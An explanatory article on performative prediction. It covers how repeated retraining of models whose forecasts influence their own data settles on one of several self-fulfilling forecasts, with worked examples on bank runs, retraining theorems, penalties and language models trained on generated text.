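# How repeated retraining settles on one of several self-fulfilling forecasts

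## Forecasts that change what they predict, and models retrained on the result

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that influence the events they forecast. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a navigation service that recommends an empty road soon fills it with traffic. When a machine-learning model makes the forecasts, developers retrain it on recent data, which the previous version's forecasts have already influenced.

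A bank may set the interest rate on a loan according to its estimate of the risk that the applicant will default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how a forecast can be self-fulfilling, since a high estimate leads to a high rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank forecasts that 5 per cent of a group of applicants will default. It charges them a low rate, their repayments are light, and 5 per cent default. If it instead forecasts 30 per cent for the same people, it charges a high rate, their repayments are heavy, and 30 per cent default. Either forecast turns out exactly right, so an auditor who checked it against the loan records would find no error.

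If the bank starts with a forecast between 5 and 30 per cent and keeps retraining on its latest loans, the forecast will drift and may well settle at one of those two values. *Selection* here means that the procedure ends at one forecast that comes true when others would have come true as well. It doesn't imply that anyone at the bank chose that forecast.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were in general impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon each published a formal reply in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast can draw voters toward the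 leader or the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, both replies showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some public forecast comes true. They proved only that such a forecast exists and, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, left open how to find it efficiently. Economists built on the result, notably in the theory of rational expectations, while researchers in statistics and machine learning continued to assume that models do not affect the source of their data. Perdomo and his co-authors dropped that assumption in a paper that first appeared in 2020, and most of the vocabulary below is theirs.

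### The general model

A model has parameters θ. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of data that arises once that model is in use. A data point z usually pairs some features of a person, such as income and open credit lines, with an outcome, such as default. Deployment can shift both. Applicants who face higher rates default more often, and applicants who know about the model may rearrange their finances to look creditworthy. D(θ) depends only on the current model, not on the models the bank deployed before it. The bank does not know the map and sees only samples from D(θ) for the models it has deployed.

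Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on data point z. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ).

The model's parameters affect the performative risk through both the loss and the data. A developer can therefore lower the risk by fitting the existing data better, or by deploying a model that makes the data easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

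A *stable point* is a model that already fits its own data as well as any model can:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₛ).

This definition holds the data distribution fixed while θ varies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the resulting data give no reason to change the model, even though another model might do better on the data that it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in practice, one can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, refitting on the resulting data and looking for a change. Checking that it has the lowest performative risk, however, requires knowing what would have happened under every model that was not deployed.

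Two procedures for retraining recur throughout the literature. *Full retraining*, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, fits a new model completely to the latest data, deploys it, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ).

*Repeated gradient descent* takes one step downhill on the latest data before each new deployment:

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)]), with z from D(θₜ).

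Here η is the *step size*, and Π moves the result back into the permitted range if the step has left it. The gradient ∇ applies only to the loss, so the procedure treats the data as if the model had not influenced them. The *performative gradient*, which is the gradient of PR(θ), also includes how the data would respond to a change in the model.

A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature x equals +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and heads then comes up with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Under squared loss, the only stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ = ε = 0.2. For x = +1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which is the true probability. The model with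 the lowest risk forecasts about 0.83 when the true probability is about 0.77. This forecast is too high, but the model's expected loss is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

### One forecast and one curve

Much of this still holds in a much simpler setting with no features and a single event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The model is then one number, the announced probability p, and the distribution map reduces to a *response curve* f, where announcing p makes the event happen with probability f(p). A *self-fulfilling forecast* is a p for which f(p) = p.

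Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, supply a curve for the bank run. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a run, readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so only these three forecasts come true. For example, if the newspaper announces 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476, and if it announces 0.7, the probability is 0.718.

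Whether stability and truth coincide depends on how one grades the forecast. A *scoring rule* S(p, y) awards points to the forecast p when the outcome is y. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so nobody can expect to score higher by announcing any probability other than the true one. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a lower expected score. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The negative of the logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

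A forecast s is stable if no other forecast has a higher expected score when the event's probability is held at f(s), so that S(s, f(s)) ≥ S(p, f(s)) for every p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones. Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the bank-run paper, give a short proof in a post on the Alignment Forum.

- Suppose f(s) = s. Then S(s, f(s)) = S(s, s) ≥ S(p, s) = S(p, f(s)), where the inequality is just properness. So s is stable.
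- Suppose s is stable. Against an event of probability f(s), strict properness leaves only one forecast with the top score, namely f(s). Since s has the top score, s = f(s).

The proof needs both assumptions. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not a proper measure, because the forecast that minimises it is 1 whenever the event is more likely than not. If f(1) = 0.8, a forecast of 1 is stable under absolute error even though the event happens only 80% of the time. The model must also be able to output any probability. A linear model with a few parameters may be the best linear fit to its own data and still misstate the risk of many individual borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list this as one of the differences between the machine-learning setting and that of 1954.

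The two retraining procedures become very simple for the loss ½(p − y)². Suppose the current forecast is p, so that the event has probability f(p). The expected loss of a candidate forecast r on these data has derivative r − f(p), which is zero at r = f(p). Full retraining therefore replaces the forecast by the frequency it has just produced:

p → f(p).

A gradient step evaluates the same derivative at r = p and moves against it:

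p → p + η(f(p) − p).

With η = 1, the gradient step is identical to full retraining. With η = 0.5, it moves the forecast half as far. Starting from 0.5 on the bank-run curve, full retraining moves the forecast to 0.476 and the gradient step moves it to 0.488. Treutlein and Hudson show that if the developer uses another differentiable proper scoring rule, the gradient is f(p) − p times a factor that depends on the rule and is never negative, so the factor can change the length of the step but not reverse its direction.

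For comparison, the performative gradient for this loss is p − f(p) + (½ − p) f′(p). Ordinary retraining leaves out the last term. At a self-fulfilling forecast, p − f(p) is zero but the last term usually isn't, so a procedure that followed the performative gradient would generally move away from a forecast that was true.

### Why a curve can cross the diagonal several times

If f(p) is plotted against p in a unit square, the self-fulfilling forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p. Simon's argument that at least one exists can be seen on this graph. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

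The curve can cross the diagonal more than once. After dropping below the diagonal, it can climb back over, provided that it rises more steeply than the diagonal somewhere. The *feedback slope* is how much the best-fitting forecast moves when the deployed forecast moves by one unit, which in the one-number case is f′(p). A slope above one means that a small change in the forecast produces a larger change in the outcome. This is plausible in the middle of the range for a bank run. Few depositors react to a 5 per cent warning, many react to the difference between 50 and 65 per cent, and by 95 per cent most of those who would withdraw have already done so. On the curve of Oesterheld and colleagues, the slope is 0.4 at the lowest crossing, 1.225 at the middle one and 0.64 at the highest.

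If the lending bank's curve is continuous and crosses the diagonal downward at both 5 and 30 per cent, it must cross back upward somewhere in between, which gives a third self-fulfilling forecast. If the slope is below one everywhere, the curve can cross the diagonal at most once.

The 1954 argument is weakest in its assumption that outcomes respond continuously to the forecast. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel (1995), hold that continuous reactions are so unlike social life that the result rarely applies. They have a point, at least for institutions that act on thresholds. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off, so that a tiny change in the forecast can produce a jump in the outcome. He also constructs a curve with f(p) = p + 0.01 up to p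 = 0.5 and f(p) = p − 0.01 above it. This curve jumps over the diagonal without meeting it, so no single forecast comes true. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number can still be right on average. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit when he extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. Unless the public prediction rests on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved.

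### Why accuracy cannot rank the crossings

Depositors care a great deal whether the probability of a run is 0.1 or 0.9, but measures of accuracy don't capture that preference. All three self-fulfilling forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as forecast. At a self-fulfilling forecast s, the expected value of the loss ½(s − y)² is ½s(1 − s). This is 0.045 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so expected loss is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably collapse. The loss is higher at 0.6, where it is 0.12, only because the outcome is harder to predict.

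The tie results from the particular numbers used here, but breaking it does not help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the expected score of a true forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so among several self-fulfilling forecasts, the lowest or the highest always has the best score. If the top crossing moves from 0.9 to 0.95, its expected loss falls to about 0.024, and the forecast of a near-certain bank run becomes the most accurate of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

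A calibrated forecaster can still have the worst possible loss. On Perdomo's curve with the jump, a forecaster who randomises around 0.5 can pass any continuous calibration test to within any chosen tolerance, but has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces on that curve. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of 0.01, because the event would then almost never happen.

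Retraining does not make even these comparisons between crossings, because both update rules use only the gap between f(p) and p at the current forecast.

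## When retraining has only one destination

If a model affects its data only weakly, retraining ends at the same stable point whichever model the developer deployed first. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for full retraining in the general model, using three constants.

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the deployed model affects the data. The distance between the distributions D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between the models θ and φ. Distance between distributions here means the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
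- The joint smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. If the parameters or the data point move by one unit, the gradient changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. As the parameters vary, the loss bends upward at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)x².

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and full retraining approaches it from every starting model. Each round multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most εβ/γ.

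To see why, imagine two developers who face the same population but start from different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that full retraining produces from the data collected after θ is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the following short version of the proof.

1. The two developers' data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. Evaluate any one model on both sets of data. By smoothness, its average gradients on the two sets differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
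3. G(φ) is the best fit to the data of φ, so its average gradient on those data is zero. On the data of θ, its average gradient is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. By strong convexity, the average gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. The best fit to the data of θ is G(θ), so ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance between the two developers' models, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it remains. Two different stable points cannot coexist under these conditions, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. The starting model affects how long retraining takes, but every starting model leads to the same stable point.

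For a single probability under the loss ½(p − y)², β and γ both equal 1, and ε is the steepest slope of the response curve in either direction. The theorem then requires the slope to stay between −1 and 1. The bank-run curve's slope peaks at about 1.245 near p = 0.53, modestly above this limit, and the curve has three self-fulfilling forecasts.

When the condition fails, there can still be only one stable point, but retraining may not reach it. A straight response curve with slope −2 crosses the diagonal once, but full retraining overshoots the crossing by more each time. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss βyθ is not strongly convex, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The only stable point is 0, but from any other start the model soon jumps back and forth between 1 and −1, however small ε is. For repeated gradient descent, they prove a similar convergence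 theorem with a stricter limit on ε and a limit on the step size.

Another of their theorems places every stable point within 2Lε/γ of every model with the lowest performative risk, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The theorem holds even when there are several stable points, but for a single probability under the same squared loss, it doesn't limit how much selection among them matters. In that case L is 1, and two crossings require a slope of at least 1 somewhere between them. The bound is therefore at least 2, while any two probabilities are at most 1 apart.

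### Predictions instead of parameters

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. But people usually respond to a network's predictions, and the squared error is strongly convex in the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore measures the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ, so two networks with different weights but identical predictions count as the same model.

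Mofakhami and colleagues require that √(Cε) · M/γ < 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much rarer deployment can make any kind of person in the data. The sensitivity ε is now measured with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two probability densities. The divergence is finite only if deployment neither creates new kinds of data nor eliminates existing ones. They also construct a case in which ε is measured with the earth mover's distance instead, and retraining alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

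This condition can be much stricter than uniqueness requires. For a single probability under squared loss, it means a slope below √(f(p)(1 − f(p))), which is at most ½.

The conclusion also depends on which prediction functions the network can represent. If the average of any two available functions is also available, there is one stable set of predictions and retraining converges to it. A network of fixed size generally lacks this property. For such a network, Mofakhami and colleagues show only that, with squared loss and a condition twice as strict, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the predictions that would be stable if every function were available. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the right functions, but it could contain several stable networks. They first published the theorem without this distinction and added it in a correction.

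They also trained a small network on real credit records and simulated how applicants would react. Applicants the network rated as risky were more likely to replace features, such as their number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. Retraining settled as expected in the settings the theorem covers. The plots track loss and accuracy over the rounds, so they are evidence that retraining settles, but not that different starting networks end with the same predictions.

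### A penalty that tames strong feedback

All these results require the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains a single destination under arbitrarily strong feedback by changing what the developer minimises. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. If the platform deploys the prediction h for a video, the average watch time is

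αf* + βh,

where f* is a *stable signal*, such as the quality of the video, which does not depend on the model. From here on, β is the strength of the feedback and not the smoothness constant.

The platform retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty δh², which favours predictions close to zero. Developers often add such penalties, a practice called regularization, so that a model does not fit the accidents of its training data. For a video with average watch time m, the best candidate prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², which gives a = m/(1 + δ). Full retraining is therefore the update

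h → (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ).

Its only fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), provided that β ≠ 1 + δ. Each round multiplies the gap between the current prediction and this fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every start if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. Without a penalty, the feedback slope β must therefore lie between −1 and 1. With a penalty, the platform can make retraining converge for any positive β by choosing a large enough δ. Deployment may also change how often each video appears in the data, but this doesn't affect the result as long as every video still appears, because the platform fits each video separately.

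Suppose that αf* = 0.2, β = 1.5 and δ = 1. The update is then h → 0.1 + 0.75h. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.1, 0.175 and 0.231, while starting from 1 it gives 0.85, 0.738 and 0.653. Both sequences converge to 0.4. But when the platform predicts 0.4, the average outcome is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The prediction is only half that, and further retraining will not correct it.

The only prediction that comes true in this example is −0.4, since 0.2 + 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.4. It is the stable point of the loss without the penalty, and it makes no sense as a watch time. Retraining without the penalty would move away from it anyway, from 0.4 to 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3. (Hardt shows that the platform can work out β, and from it the unpenalized stable point, by comparing successive models.)

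So the price of a unique destination is a forecast that is not self-fulfilling. At Hardt's fixed point, the average outcome is always 1 + δ times the prediction. The size of the penalty also decides where retraining settles, as the same example shows with other values of δ:

| Penalty δ | Prediction at which retraining settles | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
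| 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The same thing happens on a curve with several self-fulfilling forecasts. The bank-run curve, for example, has crossings at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Adding a penalty with δ = 0.25 that pulls the forecast toward 0 brings the steepest slope of the update just below 1, so only one destination remains. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 0.07, and the run happens with probability 0.09. With an equally strong penalty toward 1, retraining settles at about 0.94, and the probability of a run is 0.92. In both cases the starting forecast no longer matters. The developer decides whether a run is likely by choosing which value the penalty favours, perhaps without realising it.

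Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the *direction* of the stable signal, meaning that the predictions rank the videos in order of quality even if every number is too high or too low. For example, he says that if a click is 90 per cent display ranking and 10 per cent item quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, that is true without any penalty, since 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, but it takes 22 rounds to reduce the initial error to a tenth.

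Retraining preserves the ranking only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose quality contributes 0.3 to video A's watch time and 0.2 to video B's, with β = 0.5 for A, β = 1.5 for B, and δ = 1. Retraining then settles at 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt also considers feedback that varies between items and over time. He proves that the starting model's influence still dies out if β stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1 + δ, but acknowledges that when feedback varies between items, the stable point may not lie in the direction of f*. In practice, a platform's display probably affects some videos much more than others.

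### Normalizing the predictions

If the platform uses its predictions only to rank videos, it can rescale them after each round instead of adding a penalty. It treats the predictions for all videos as one vector and divides that vector by its length before deployment. If the deployed vector is z, retraining produces αf* + βz, which the platform again rescales to length 1. The stable signal adds the same αf* in every round, moving the predictions toward f*, and the rescaling keeps the model's own contribution, βz, from growing.

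Let φₜ be the angle between the deployed vector and the stable signal after t rounds, with f* also of length 1. For any α > 0 and β ≥ 0, Hardt proves that

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))ᵗ · tan(φ₀/2),

unless the starting vector points exactly away from the signal. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within about 32 degrees of it after ten rounds and within 10 degrees after twenty. Once the platform deploys f* itself, outcomes average (α + β)f*, or 1.7 times the prediction, so here too the level is wrong.

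The excluded start is only a technicality with thousands of videos, but it matters with a single forecast, which can point in only two directions, positive and negative. If z = −1 in the same example, retraining gives 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, which the platform rescales to −1 again. A model that starts on the wrong side stays there, so in one dimension the procedure has two destinations whenever β exceeds α. Hardt's extension to feedback that differs between directions also requires that the start not point too far away from the signal. A random start in a high-dimensional space almost always meets this condition.

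### Language models that train on their own output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the preceding text. Developers train new models on text from the web, which increasingly contains the output of older ones. Hardt treats the real text as a stable signal and the generated text as feedback. Let P* be the distribution of next tokens in real text and Pₜ the distribution that the current model predicts. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the current model and the rest is fresh real text, training on unlimited data with cross-entropy loss reproduces the mixture:

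Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ. Any constant share of fresh text therefore eventually removes the initial model's influence, even if 99 per cent of the data is synthetic. If λ = 1, each model reproduces its predecessor exactly, so retraining never changes the initial model. The response curve is then f(p) = p, which lies on the diagonal, and every forecast is self-fulfilling.

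Between these cases, the share of fresh text can shrink over time. Hardt proves that the initial model's influence disappears if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity or some round uses only fresh text. It disappears with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the initial gap shrinks towards exactly half its size, even though every round includes some real text.

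Developers often keep old training data, which greatly slows convergence. If 10 per cent of each new batch is real and the developer trains only on the latest batch, 22 rounds reduce the gap to a tenth. If the developer instead adds each batch to a growing pool, the gap falls in proportion to t raised to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its present size would then take about ten billion times as many rounds as the developer has already run, so no developer would ever reach the single destination that the theorem still guarantees.

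*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence only for a model that starts close to the best available fit to real data. The proof also requires less than half as much generated data as real data, and even less if the best available model fits the real data imperfectly. These conditions are sufficient, but whether they are necessary remains an open question.

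The results differ mainly because Hardt works directly with the predicted probabilities and assumes that each round finds the best possible fit, while Bertrand and colleagues work with the model's parameters and assume that each round finds the local optimum nearest the previous model, as fine-tuning does in practice. A poor initial model may therefore lead to a different local optimum, even with plenty of real data. However, their procedure does not need fresh real data, because it reuses the same real dataset in every round.

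They also show that a model changes when it is retrained on a finite sample of its own output. If a developer repeatedly fits a normal distribution to a finite sample from the previous fit, the spread shrinks toward zero, and larger samples only slow the decline. In their experiments on small photographs and faces, every image generator that trained only on its own output deteriorated. One diffusion model remained stable on the photographs even with equal numbers of real and generated images, but on the faces it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Real systems therefore do not match Hardt's idealised result for λ = 1.

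### What selection requires

Strong feedback can lead retraining to one of several stable points only if the response also bends or reaches a limit, which gives the forecast somewhere to stop. Hardt's watch-time formula is a straight line without limits. If its slope exceeds 1, it has only one stable point, and unpenalized retraining moves away from that point indefinitely.

Hardt's own extension to yes-or-no events supplies an example. Write the forecast as a logit, h = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of one half and goes to plus or minus infinity as the event becomes certain or impossible. Suppose that the logit of the event's true probability is 0.2 + 1.5h, the same signal and feedback as before. Full retraining with logistic loss and no penalty then follows the straight-line update

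h → 0.2 + 1.5h.

The only finite fixed point is again −0.4, which is now a sensible forecast of about 40 per cent. But each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. From a start at 50 per cent, the forecast rises to 55, 62 and 72 per cent, and after seven rounds it is 99.8 per cent. From a start at 35 per cent, it falls below 2 per cent in the same number of rounds. The forecast approaches 100 per cent from any start above the fixed point and 0 per cent from any start below it, and both extreme forecasts come true in the limit.

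The update is a straight line in logits, but in probabilities it is an S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, about 0.4 and 1. This pattern is typical when the forecast is a single probability. A continuous response curve must stay between 0 and 1, so if it crosses the diagonal upward strictly between those values, there are at least two other self-fulfilling forecasts, one on each side of the crossing.

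Capping the probability doesn't give retraining several destinations unless the curve also crosses the diagonal with a slope above 1. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 1.5p, capped at 1. The slope is above 1 over much of the range, but the curve stays above the diagonal until p = 1. Retraining therefore leads to a forecast of 1 from any starting point, so the destination is as predictable as it is under weak feedback.

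### Several models at once

A model's feedback may also pass through other models. Two banks that lend to the same people affect each other's default records, and trading systems change the prices from which their competitors learn. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) describe these effects with a table of numbers, the *reflexivity matrix* Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how far model i's best fit moves when model j moves by one unit. The matrix's *spectral radius*, ρ(Γ), is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each round as it passes from model to model.

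If ρ(Γ) < 1, there is exactly one combination of models in which each is the best fit to the data they jointly produce, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. With a single model, the condition ρ(Γ) < 1 reduces to that of Perdomo and colleagues.

Individually weak effects can add up to strong feedback. If ten models each have an effect of 0.15 on themselves and on every other model, the spectral radius is 1.5. The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If each of five models affects only the next one in a ring, with strength 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8 and retraining converges. An earlier test that combined all the effects into one number would give about 1.8 for the ring and could not confirm that retraining converges.

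The theorem assumes that every developer retrains at the same time and finds the exact best fit. It also requires each loss to be strongly convex and lets parameters take any value, so it doesn't directly cover forecasts confined between 0 and 1. A spectral radius above 1 does not prove there are several equilibria, or even that retraining is unstable. Mahrous and Di Pietro's negative result concerns a family of linear systems they built for the purpose, in which noise hides which of two environments the developers are in. Each environment still has only one equilibrium. They also point out that a penalty pulling each model toward a fixed reference can bring the radius back below 1, but generally changes the equilibrium.

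Once the response has limits, several models with weak effects can have more than one destination when they retrain together, even if each would have only one when retrained alone. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts of the same bank run, with logits h₁ and h₂, and the logit of the run's probability is 0.2 + 0.75h₁ + 0.75h₂. If only one newspaper retrains, its feedback is 0.75 and it settles on the same forecast wherever it starts. If both retrain, they publish the same forecast after one round, and the feedback is then 1.5. With repeated retraining, the run's probability approaches 1 if the average of their starting logits is above −0.4, and 0 if it is below. A newspaper that measured only the effect of its own forecast would find a feedback of 0.75 and might wrongly conclude that its starting forecast did not matter.

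## How the starting model and its history decide the destination

In the example of the two newspapers, the starting forecasts decided whether a bank run became almost certain or almost impossible. A stable point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting models from which a procedure ends at that point. For a single forecast and a response curve that rises throughout, a graph shows the basins. Retraining raises the forecast where the curve is above the diagonal and lowers it where the curve is below. It can't move the forecast past a crossing, because if p is greater than a self-fulfilling forecast s, then f(p) is greater than f(s), which equals s. The forecast therefore keeps moving in one direction and settles at the next crossing.

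Retraining moves forecasts on either side toward a crossing where the slope is below 1 and away from a crossing where it is above 1, so the second kind of crossing marks the boundary between two basins. On the bank-run curve, every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9.

### A curve with certainty at both ends

Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, work through a curve on which the boundary is harder to guess:

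f(p) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (p − 1)²)) for p between 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

A forecast of 0 makes the event impossible and a forecast of 1 makes it certain, so both come true. The curve is also nearly flat at each end and steep in between. It crosses the diagonal once more at about 0.227, where its slope is about 2.2. Full retraining from two starts on either side of that crossing gives these forecasts:

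| Round | Start at 0.25 | Start at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

The two developers' starting forecasts differ by five percentage points, but after six rounds the event almost always happens for one developer and never happens for the other. Near the crossing at 0.227, each round roughly doubles the forecast's distance from the crossing. A forecast that starts very close to it therefore takes longer to settle, and sampling noise in an early batch could decide which side it ends up on. The basins are also unequal, since any developer who starts in the upper 77 per cent of the range ends at 1. This includes a developer with no information who starts at 0.5.

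### Estimating a basin without following every path

If a model has one parameter, a developer who knows the curve can draw it. The basins of a model with thousands of parameters are regions in a space with too many dimensions to plot. Dong and colleagues look for a way to identify part of a basin without retraining from every point in it.

In the limit of very small steps, repeated gradient descent amounts to descending the performative risk with an added disturbance. For a single forecast under the loss ½(p − y)², the disturbance is (½ − p) f′(p), the term of the performative gradient that ordinary retraining leaves out. Descent without the disturbance is easy to analyse, because the risk falls until the model reaches a minimum. If the disturbance is small enough, the risk should still fall under retraining.

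Dong and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the destination, positive everywhere else nearby, and decreasing along every path. A rough analogy is the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If friction makes the marble lose height whenever it moves, it can't climb out, and it comes to rest at the bottom. Their function is V(θ) = PR(θ) − PR(θ*), where PR is the performative risk and θ* is one of its local minima.

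Let d be the distance between a model and θ*. Their theorem assumes that within some radius r of θ*,

- V lies between c₁d² and c₂d²;
- the size of the performative gradient lies between c₃d and c₄d;
- the size of the disturbance is at most εd, where ε < c₃²/c₄.

Every model that starts within √(c₁/c₂) · r of θ* then converges to θ*. The proof first shows that V decreases. Descent of the risk reduces V at a rate of at least (c₃d)², the disturbance raises it at a rate of at most c₄d · εd, and the condition on ε makes the first rate larger. The second step shows that the model stays in the region where the assumptions hold. It starts with V below c₁r², and every model at distance r has V of at least c₁r², so V would have to increase for it to leave. If the disturbance doesn't vanish at θ*, a longer version of the theorem guarantees only that the model ends up in a neighbourhood of θ*.

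For the destination 0 in their example, Dong and colleagues take r = 0.4 and find c₁ = 0.50 and c₂ = 1.78. The formula then gives a safe region of 0.21, just inside the true basin, which extends to 0.227. But this calculation omits the condition on ε. The performative risk on this curve peaks at about 0.40, where its gradient is zero, so c₃ is also zero and no disturbance is small enough to meet the condition. The condition holds only up to a radius of about 0.06, so the theorem as stated covers only starting points below that.

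The figure of 0.21 is still correct as a claim about the basin. V falls under retraining from every start between 0 and 0.227, so checking V directly identifies the whole basin. The theorem misses most of the basin because it replaces the shape of the curve with four constants.

The performative risk peaks at 0.40, so a developer who descends it ends at 0 from any start below 0.40, whereas ordinary retraining ends at 0 only from starts below 0.227. From a start of 0.3, for example, descending the risk leads to 0 and retraining leads to 1.

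### When the disturbance helps

Dong and colleagues also give a condition that needs no constants, which they call *performative alignment*. Let A be the direction in which retraining moves the model and B the disturbance. The condition is

|B|² ≤ ⟨A, B⟩,

where the right-hand side is the inner product of the two. It means that the disturbance never pushes against the descent of the performative risk. If it holds around a local minimum of the risk, retraining from nearby converges to that minimum.

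For a single forecast below ½ and a rising curve, the condition becomes (½ − p) f′(p) ≤ f(p) − p. Dong and colleagues state this inequality backwards, as an upper limit on f(p) − p. The correct form holds on their example curve only between about 0.40 and 0.5. It fails near 0 and near 1, although retraining reaches both. Near 0 it would fail on any curve that starts at 0 and rises, because it requires f(p) to be greater than p, which would make retraining move away from 0.

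A weaker test that works better here is whether retraining moves the forecast in the same direction as descending the risk would. V falls whenever it does, and on the example curve this holds everywhere except between 0.227 and 0.40.

### How much the method requires

Retraining can increase the performative risk, although the whole approach treats it as an approximate way of reducing that risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), which first compared stable points to echo chambers, constructs a problem where this happens. In one instance, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point z is always 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + ½θ². Full retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 in each round, so a start of 0.8 leads to 0.6, then 0.45, and eventually toward 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.16 to −0.09 to −0.05 over these rounds and is highest at 0, so retraining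 converges from every start to the worst available model.

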